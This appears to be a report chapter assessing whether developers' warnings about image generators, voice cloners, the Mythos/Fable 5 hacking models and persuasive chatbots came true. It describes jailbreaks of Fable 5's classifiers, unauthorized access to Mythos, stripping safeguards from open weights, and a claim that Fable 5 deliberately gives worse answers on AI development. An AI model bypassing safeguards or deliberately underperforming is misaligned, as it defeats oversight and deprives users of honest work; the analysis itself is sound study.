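Stability AI first gave the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to researchers, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. It published them for everyone on 22 August 2022, less than five months after OpenAI's April preview and five weeks before OpenAI dropped its waiting list. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) described the model as similar to DALL·E with one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing". Stable Diffusion needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

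Stable Diffusion had safeguards, but they depended on the user's cooperation. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removed unwanted images by default but that users could easily adjust. Hany Farid, who studies faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that the model had "zero guardrails". This was a slight exaggeration, but it was true for anyone willing to switch off the classifier. His group needed about an hour to get a copy running.

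Stable Diffusion's developers built on their own earlier work on latent diffusion, a method that Google Research was already using as a comparison for Imagen. The excitement over DALL·E 2 may have brought the project money and attention, but the research was under way by then, so the encouragement to competitors that OpenAI worried about probably does not explain the model's origin.

From late August, keeping DALL·E 2's weights private did little to stop a determined person from making harmful images. The filters on OpenAI's service still mattered for people who used it, perhaps because it was easier to use or because they did not own a suitable computer.

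### Counting abuse images

The best long-running figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation legally permitted to view and assess child sexual abuse material. It began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023. Its totals cover items that its analysts examined and judged realistic and criminal.

*Harm without limits* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), puts the 2025 total at 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024, when the total was about 7,000. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the IWF's count of reports, each of which can contain many images. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) compares the number of still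 images in the first half of 2026 with the number in all of 2025.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | no figure |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| AI still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | no figure |

The 2024 figures for images are estimates worked out from the 14% rise. (The still images and videos for 2025 add up to slightly less than the published total, perhaps because the IWF revised one of the numbers.)

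The size of the increase depends heavily on the unit. Between 2024 and 2025, the combined total rose by 14%, reports rose by 154%, and videos went from almost none to thousands, but still images fell by about a third. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) states in its headline that the half-year image total was 40% above that of the previous full year, which was unusually low. The increase is still real. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's image total will be about 80% above the 2024 level.

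The IWF's figures are also incomplete. Its analysts cannot see files that people keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. They may mistake some AI images for photographs, since they can sometimes recognise a fake only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened. A rise in the count could partly reflect more searching or more reporting by the public. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse material the IWF handles.

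The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is still too large to put down to a little more searching, and it came as video generators were improving quickly. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

### Which models people used

The totals do not separate images by the model that produced them. Files sometimes carry a record of the software, but offenders can remove it, so the IWF has to rely on what its analysts see in forums where offenders discuss their tools.

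The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make child sexual abuse images, because they can run the models privately and without filters, and can train them further on abuse images. In December 2025, IWF analysts found a forum offering 202 of these customised models, some of which generated likenesses of identified victims. Users in some forums warned one another against online services such as Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the operator might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned people who tried to use such services.

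This is good evidence about offenders who take care to avoid detection, but weaker evidence about everyone else. The IWF also describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs. Police or reporters linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes affected more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. A teenager can use an app without knowing what model it runs, and the accounts of these cases do not identify one.

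In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE Project, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 2026). Report Remove, the service that collected the reports, did not establish that AI was used in each case, and some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

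Sexual deepfakes of adults were common before any of the systems withheld in 2022 existed. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic, and nearly all of those showed women. Most of the videos it counted swapped one person's face onto another's body. Image generators therefore made an existing kind of abuse easier, which is one reason predictions of sexual misuse were fairly likely to be right.

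Hosted systems can also do a lot of damage when their safeguards are weak. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised versions of photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That category is much broader than illegal images, so the estimate cannot be compared with the IWF's figure. In January the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations, which are not findings that a company broke the law. But the images can at least be traced to a particular system, which xAI was hosting.

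Grok suggests that open weights are not the only cause of misuse. xAI had the control over its service that Stability AI gave up, but for a while it did not use that control well. OpenAI combined hosting with filters and a slow rollout for DALL·E 2, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

### Voice generators

Developers have been slower to release systems that copy voices. Microsoft researchers introduced VALL-E in January 2023 and reported that it could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. They warned that people might use it to impersonate someone or fool voice identification systems. Microsoft did not release VALL-E. In 2024 the company described its successor, VALL-E 2, as purely a research project and had no plans to release it to the public.

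In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could imitate a voice from a 15-second sample. It gave the system to a few partners, who had to get the speaker's consent. OpenAI was particularly worried about imitation in an election year, and recommended that banks stop using voices to confirm customers' identities. It had not decided whether to offer the system more widely, and a year later it still had not expanded access.

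By then, people were using other tools for what OpenAI feared. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs, a commercial online service. American regulators later imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had commissioned it. Also early that year, a worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with convincing fakes of his colleagues.

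These cases show that the fears were realistic, but not how often such fraud happens. They also don't show what Voice Engine or VALL-E would have added, since criminals had alternatives. At least one of those was a hosted product, so open weights were not necessary for the harm. Neither company opened its system to the public, so researchers could not compare the warning with what happened after a release.

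### Predictions and revisions

The developers' predictions about images were broadly right. OpenAI expected people to try to make sexual images and fakes of real people, and they did. Google expected problems with pictures of people, and these occurred. But neither OpenAI's DALL·E 2 page nor Google's Imagen page mentioned children, although abuse images of children became the best-documented serious harm from this technology.

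Image generators led to serious harm much sooner than GPT-2 did. Part of the reason is probably that a false news story does little unless people read and believe it, whereas a sexual image of a real child harms the child as soon as others see it, even if everyone knows it is fake. There was also an existing group of people who wanted such images and were willing to learn to use difficult software. Few people had both the motive and the skill to misuse GPT-2.

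The harm came after the releases of both Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, which were too close together for timing alone to show which one led to it. The offenders' preference for open models is better evidence of the source. OpenAI's restrictions therefore look sensible for its own product but of limited use to the world. A researcher who watched only DALL·E 2 after September 2022 could have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated.

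OpenAI did not revise its views on image generators as openly as it had on GPT-2. In 2022 it justified wider access to DALL·E 2 by citing improved filters, but did not say whether it now thought the underlying danger was larger or smaller. Raghavan frankly admitted error in his post, but he was writing about a faulty product, not Google's original decision to withhold Imagen.

Some outsiders judged the delay by whether it lost customers rather than whether the caution had protected anyone. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who thought DALL·E had "missed the boat" because competitors had appeared while people waited. One comment is weak evidence of a general mood.

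The IWF published warnings in October 2023 and July 2024, the second of which predicted a rapid rise in the scale and extremity of AI abuse imagery. In 2026 it went back to its forecasts and wrote that "what was a forecast is now an established and deeply concerning reality". The IWF campaigns for tighter rules on AI companies, so it has an interest in being proved right, and its own analysts produced the numbers it used to judge its forecasts. But it published its forecast well before the surge in videos, and it has the clearest record of any organisation in this case of saying what it expected and then checking.

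## Case report: Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026

Software maintainers can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it, whereas nobody could do much to protect the victims of abusive AI images before the image generators came out. Anthropic planned its handling of Claude Mythos Preview to give maintainers that head start. It gave the model to defenders in April 2026 and sold a version of its next model with safeguards to the public in June. Around the end of August, a Chinese competitor published the weights of a roughly equivalent model.

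| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could then use a model of this class |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early Mythos Preview to its staff | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Approved organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public, with safeguards; approved organisations, with fewer |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models | Presumably approved organisations, through the older Mythos Preview |
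| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Those organisations as well |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after the government lifts the controls | The public again, with safeguards |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights | Z.ai's customers as well, with safeguards |
| About the end of August | Z.ai publishes the weights | Anyone with enough hardware |
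| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | As before |

### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic was worried about the model before announcing it. According to its *System Card* (2026), there were early signs during training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before staff used it widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Outsiders first heard of the model in March through a data leak, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

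In its 7 April announcement, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". In one of its examples, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities, and built many of the exploits, without human direction.

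Anthropic's claim about harm was mostly about other developers' models. It wrote that, given the pace of AI progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It said that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, and that cyberattacks of all kinds could become much more frequent and destructive.

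Anthropic expected others to build something similar, so keeping Mythos Preview private could only give defenders a head start. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. If both estimates were right, the head start would be too short to finish that work and could at most reduce the damage.

The warning was also narrower than the phrase "too dangerous to release", common in news reports, might suggest. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at hacking, and did so as a matter of judgement. A footnote in the system card explains that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would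 be low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was substantially uncertain about this.

Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of the same class as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards on a less risky model first. OpenAI had named no such condition for releasing GPT-2. But Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work, so outsiders could not tell in advance when it would consider the condition met.

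Until then, Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners and the other approved organisations could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

### A leak on the first day

The restrictions failed almost at once, at least on a small scale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) added that, according to Bloomberg, the group had not used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating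 a report of access through an outside vendor.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access through the approved organisations. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the forum group had got in.

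The group's restraint is weak evidence of what attackers would have done, because its members apparently had no interest in attacking anyone. The incident is better evidence of how well restricted access works. Limiting access to approved organisations in practice meant trusting every employee and contractor who could reach the model, and Anthropic could not vouch for all of them. But nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

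### What Fable 5 declines to answer

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. So on 9 June the public got access to a system at least roughly as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld nine weeks earlier, except on the subjects its classifiers covered.

Cybersecurity was the most important area the classifiers covered. They were meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving from one machine to the next. They also covered most questions about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones, because Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough. The last area was distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them.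 Anthropic feared that such a copy would lack safeguards.

Fable 5 notified users whenever it passed a request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!* says that Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

At launch, Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. It planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still in place. It also began keeping all customer data from these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

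Anthropic expected people to try to get around the classifiers, or "jailbreak" them. It worried most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in a programme that paid for discoveries, and had found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing, and Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent them all. It aimed to make finding one slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker first.

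Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the release came in June because the company felt more confident in its safeguards. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. A company about to sell shares has reason to sell its best product, but this doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had made them a condition of release in April, and it accepted that they would annoy customers by blocking legitimate work.

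Anthropic stood by its warning after the release, maintaining that the underlying model could cause serious damage without safeguards. But someone who saw only that a "too dangerous" model had gone on sale nine weeks later could easily have thought the original warning was exaggerated. Axios made the speed of the change the main point of its report, though it also explained that the public version was safer.

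### The export-control order

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a government directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the US Department of Commerce. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

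Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

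Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were simple, minor and already known. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Over the next two weeks it tested the claim that Fable 5 had added nothing. Three other models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

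This is the right comparison because a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. If Anthropic's results are correct, the Amazon report did not show Fable 5 helping anyone to do what people had feared from Mythos Preview. But the results cover only the flaws in that report, so the same technique might still have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra skill would have mattered. Anthropic also said that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, which is more reassuring but rests on its own review. In its first statement, the company had mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it brought up the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

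Anthropic attributed the episode to how it sets its classifiers. They block requests that are clearly harmful and those that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, which the company calls a safety margin and had made unusually wide for Fable 5. A weak jailbreak may therefore unlock only requests within the margin, where the answers are fairly harmless. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in this category. One drawback is that outsiders who see a model answer a request it should have blocked can't easily tell whether they have found a serious flaw or only unlocked part of the margin.

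Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

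Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing for joint research. It would also work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft had four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. No such scale existed in June, so the government had no agreed way to tell a minor failure from a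 dangerous one.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The government's worries went beyond Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The order shows that officials took the danger seriously enough to interrupt a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users, but it is not evidence that anyone had used Fable 5 to do harm. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

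### The weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview. It was therefore a generation behind the model Anthropic had withheld.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best recent open models, including GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At that gap, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's warning.

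Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities improved more than the company had intended. Z.ai sold access to the model through its own service from the start and delayed only the release of the weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

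The company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to how Anthropic had handled Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. This is a reasonable objection to Project Glasswing, which began with some of the richest technology companies in the world. Maintainers without approved access had to use a weaker model or wait for others to find the flaws in their software.

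But open weights give the same tool to attackers. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. People who run their own copies can remove all of these safeguards, which were weak to begin with. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

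GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, and by 6 October they had been public for over a month, Blanco (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3*. He also reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a closer match than the comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. Mythos Preview is the fairer comparison because it is the model Anthropic held back in April.

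GLM-5.3 is harder to run than Stable Diffusion was. It has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter, the file would be about 750 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. An attacker would have to own or rent powerful servers, which is a small obstacle for a government or an established criminal group but a larger one for an amateur.

### Later models from Anthropic

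Anthropic kept the arrangement it had introduced in June. On 6 October, it replaced Glasswing's list of partners with a larger programme that had three levels of access and was open to applications from any qualifying security team. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November, following a 5.1 version of each. Fable 5.2 was open to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

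The main changes since April were that more organisations could get the less restricted model and that the price had fallen from $25 to $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text). But Anthropic had still not offered the general public a model of this class without cybersecurity safeguards. The releases up to Fable 5.2 therefore add months of experience with safeguarded models but don't show what the public would do with one without those safeguards.

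### Three tests of one warning

Project Glasswing could test the capability claim, since dozens of outside organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software and could see whether it found real flaws. It was a poor test of the harm claim, because Anthropic had chosen users who wanted to protect their own systems and were unlikely to attack other people's.

Fable 5's public release, which also gave access to people with bad intentions, mainly tested its safeguards. An attack that depended on the model's Mythos-level skills would have been strong evidence against them. A lack of attacks could mean that the classifiers worked, that attackers preferred a service that did not keep their data for 30 days, or that the underlying skills were less useful to criminals than Anthropic thought. The June suspension does not help distinguish between these explanations, because it followed a researchers'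 report, not an attack.

In April, Anthropic feared that such skills would spread to people with no commitment to using them safely. Only the release of GLM-5.3's weights comes close to that. Anthropic's prediction of "not long" held up well, since the actual time was less than five months.

By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, however, defenders had used Mythos Preview for months, and some had the stronger Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's users could not exploit any flaws that defenders had already repaired. GLM-5.3 was also slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. These differences should make serious harm less likely than if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. If GLM-5.3 leads to few attacks, that will be evidence against the fear that the spread of these skills will soon cause severe damage, but it will not show that the defenders' head start was unnecessary.

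## Experiments on whether machine-written text convinced readers

A feared harm may fail to appear because the system could never do what its developer said it could. Researchers can check this for text generators by showing people machine-written articles and asking what they think of them. They first did this with GPT-2 in 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, and by 2026 they were testing chatbots against champion debaters. The early experiments mostly measured whether readers found a text credible, meaning that they took it for a genuine account. A text can be credible without persuading anyone, and the later experiments mostly measured persuasion, meaning whether the text changed readers' opinions.

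### GPT-2 and the North Korean cargo ship

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a transparency group, tested versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had not yet released. They published the results with Miles Brundage as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). Brundage worked for OpenAI, which had provided early access to the models, but Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds.

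They started with a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two and let it write the rest. About 500 people took part for each of three model sizes, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article. (The gap was wider in one group that OpenAI cited in August 2019, where 72% believed GPT-2 and 83% believed the Times.)

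These were GPT-2's best stories, because the researchers had generated 20 or 25 at a time and kept only two to four. They wanted to imitate a propagandist with good English and some spare time. According to the *Appendix* (2020) to their paper, they rejected stories that had bad grammar or factual errors or that wandered off topic. One reject began with "Kimi Jong Un" and ended by describing Easter cakes. The appendix also gives a non-existent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" as an example of an error they screened out, but that committee appears in one of the stories it lists as shown to readers. Many people believed the stories despite this imperfect selection.

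A propagandist who wants thousands of articles cannot check each one, so Kreps and McCain ran another test without hand-picking the stories. Solaiman and colleagues included it in OpenAI's November report. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

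The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full 1.5-billion one. If the conversion was linear, the difference between the two larger models is only about 0.06 points on each four-point question. With 200 readers per model, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though Kreps and McCain thought a larger sample would probably confirm it. The full model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Nineteen readers gave it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

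OpenAI cited the full model's small gain in credibility over the August version as a reason for releasing it. That was reasonable, since anyone who wanted credible fake news could already get nearly the same quality from the August version. But all three models scored above the middle of the credibility scale, so the experiment also supported OpenAI's original claim about what GPT-2 could do.

The readers' comments help to explain the high scores. Many could not follow a logical thread through the story. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine had written it. People who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and one wrote that "all bets are off with Trump as president". Every story in this test started from the same sentence about North Korea, so the scores might have been lower on a subject readers knew well. Readers in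 2019 also had little reason to suspect a machine, unlike readers today.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage also tested whether GPT-2 could change opinions. In the cargo-ship experiment with hand-picked stories, they asked people for their views of North Korea and its nuclear weapons before and after reading. Overall, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* reports that reading the text did little to change people's policy views. Another experiment used immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Participants read an original story, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a label disclosing the use of AI. In their summary of the work, Kreps and colleagues report that none of the stories changed attitudes toward immigration. The label made the Huffington Post version less credible to Democrats and Republicans, but it made no difference to Democrats reading the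 Fox version, which they already distrusted.

### Grover's rewritten propaganda

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested their own model, Grover, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover was the same size as GPT-2 and could write a whole article from a headline, a date, an author and the name of a website. The test used 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, real propaganda, and Grover's version of each, written from the same details. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated every article from 1 to 3 for style, for whether the content made sense, and for overall trustworthiness.

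Grover's news articles scored lower than the human-written ones, but its propaganda averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written propaganda. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. In August, OpenAI cited this result as another reason for caution.

The result is less alarming than it sounds because nobody asked the workers whether they believed the claims. For trustworthiness, they rated whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which Zellers and colleagues acknowledge mostly measures style. Grover was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles, so it may only have given the propaganda a more professional tone. Its articles also matched their headlines slightly less well than the human propaganda did, which matters if the false claim is in the headline.

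In an essay on GPT-2 that Al Majalla republished as *Not Your Father's Bots*, Kreps and McCain argue that the main falsehood usually comes in the opening, which a person writes, and the model only has to fill in a body that sounds right. If so, GPT-2's weakness at long arguments hardly mattered for this purpose, but the model was also doing the easier part of the writing.

### What makes newer models persuasive

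Newer models were not always more convincing than human writers. In one experiment, 988 people judged fake COVID-19 stories written by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to be less accurate than fake stories written by people. The bigger change came when researchers had models hold conversations instead of writing articles.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, testing 19 models on 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, then rated it again. Some participants only read a 200-word message, which moved them by an average of 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 if GPT-4.5 did. A conversation with the same model added another three or four points. A month later, 36% to 42%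 of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Even the written messages were more persuasive than GPT-2's immigration stories, which changed nobody's views. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the tasks were also different. GPT-2 imitated news reports on a subject where many Americans had firm opinions. The newer models openly argued for a position, and the researchers had picked some of the issues because public support for them was moderate.

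Model size made less difference than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, despite widespread worry about personalised propaganda. Instructing it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better. The average effect was 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

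In another technique, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had one model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer that held back its largest model would therefore not keep this ability from a determined propagandist.

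More persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would produce a maximum effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate.

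Effects on voting preferences look smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump on more than 2,000 people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

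### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows that a propagandist would gain by replacing people with a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000.

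| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were bad at spotting which claims were false.

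After the chat, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

But most of the effect on opinions wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later. These are still impressive results for one short chat, but a campaign trying to sway an election would have to reach people close to the vote or talk to them repeatedly.

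### From a participant to a public

The participants in these experiments had set aside time for a paid survey. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so they evidently found the conversations interesting. Still, they had already made time for them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because nobody knows how many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life.

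The size of the audience can easily matter more than the quality of the argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make the general point that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades them. In an invented example, if a chatbot moves 1,000 people by 13 points each and a crude post moves 200,000 people by a tenth of a point each, the post produces about 50% more total change.

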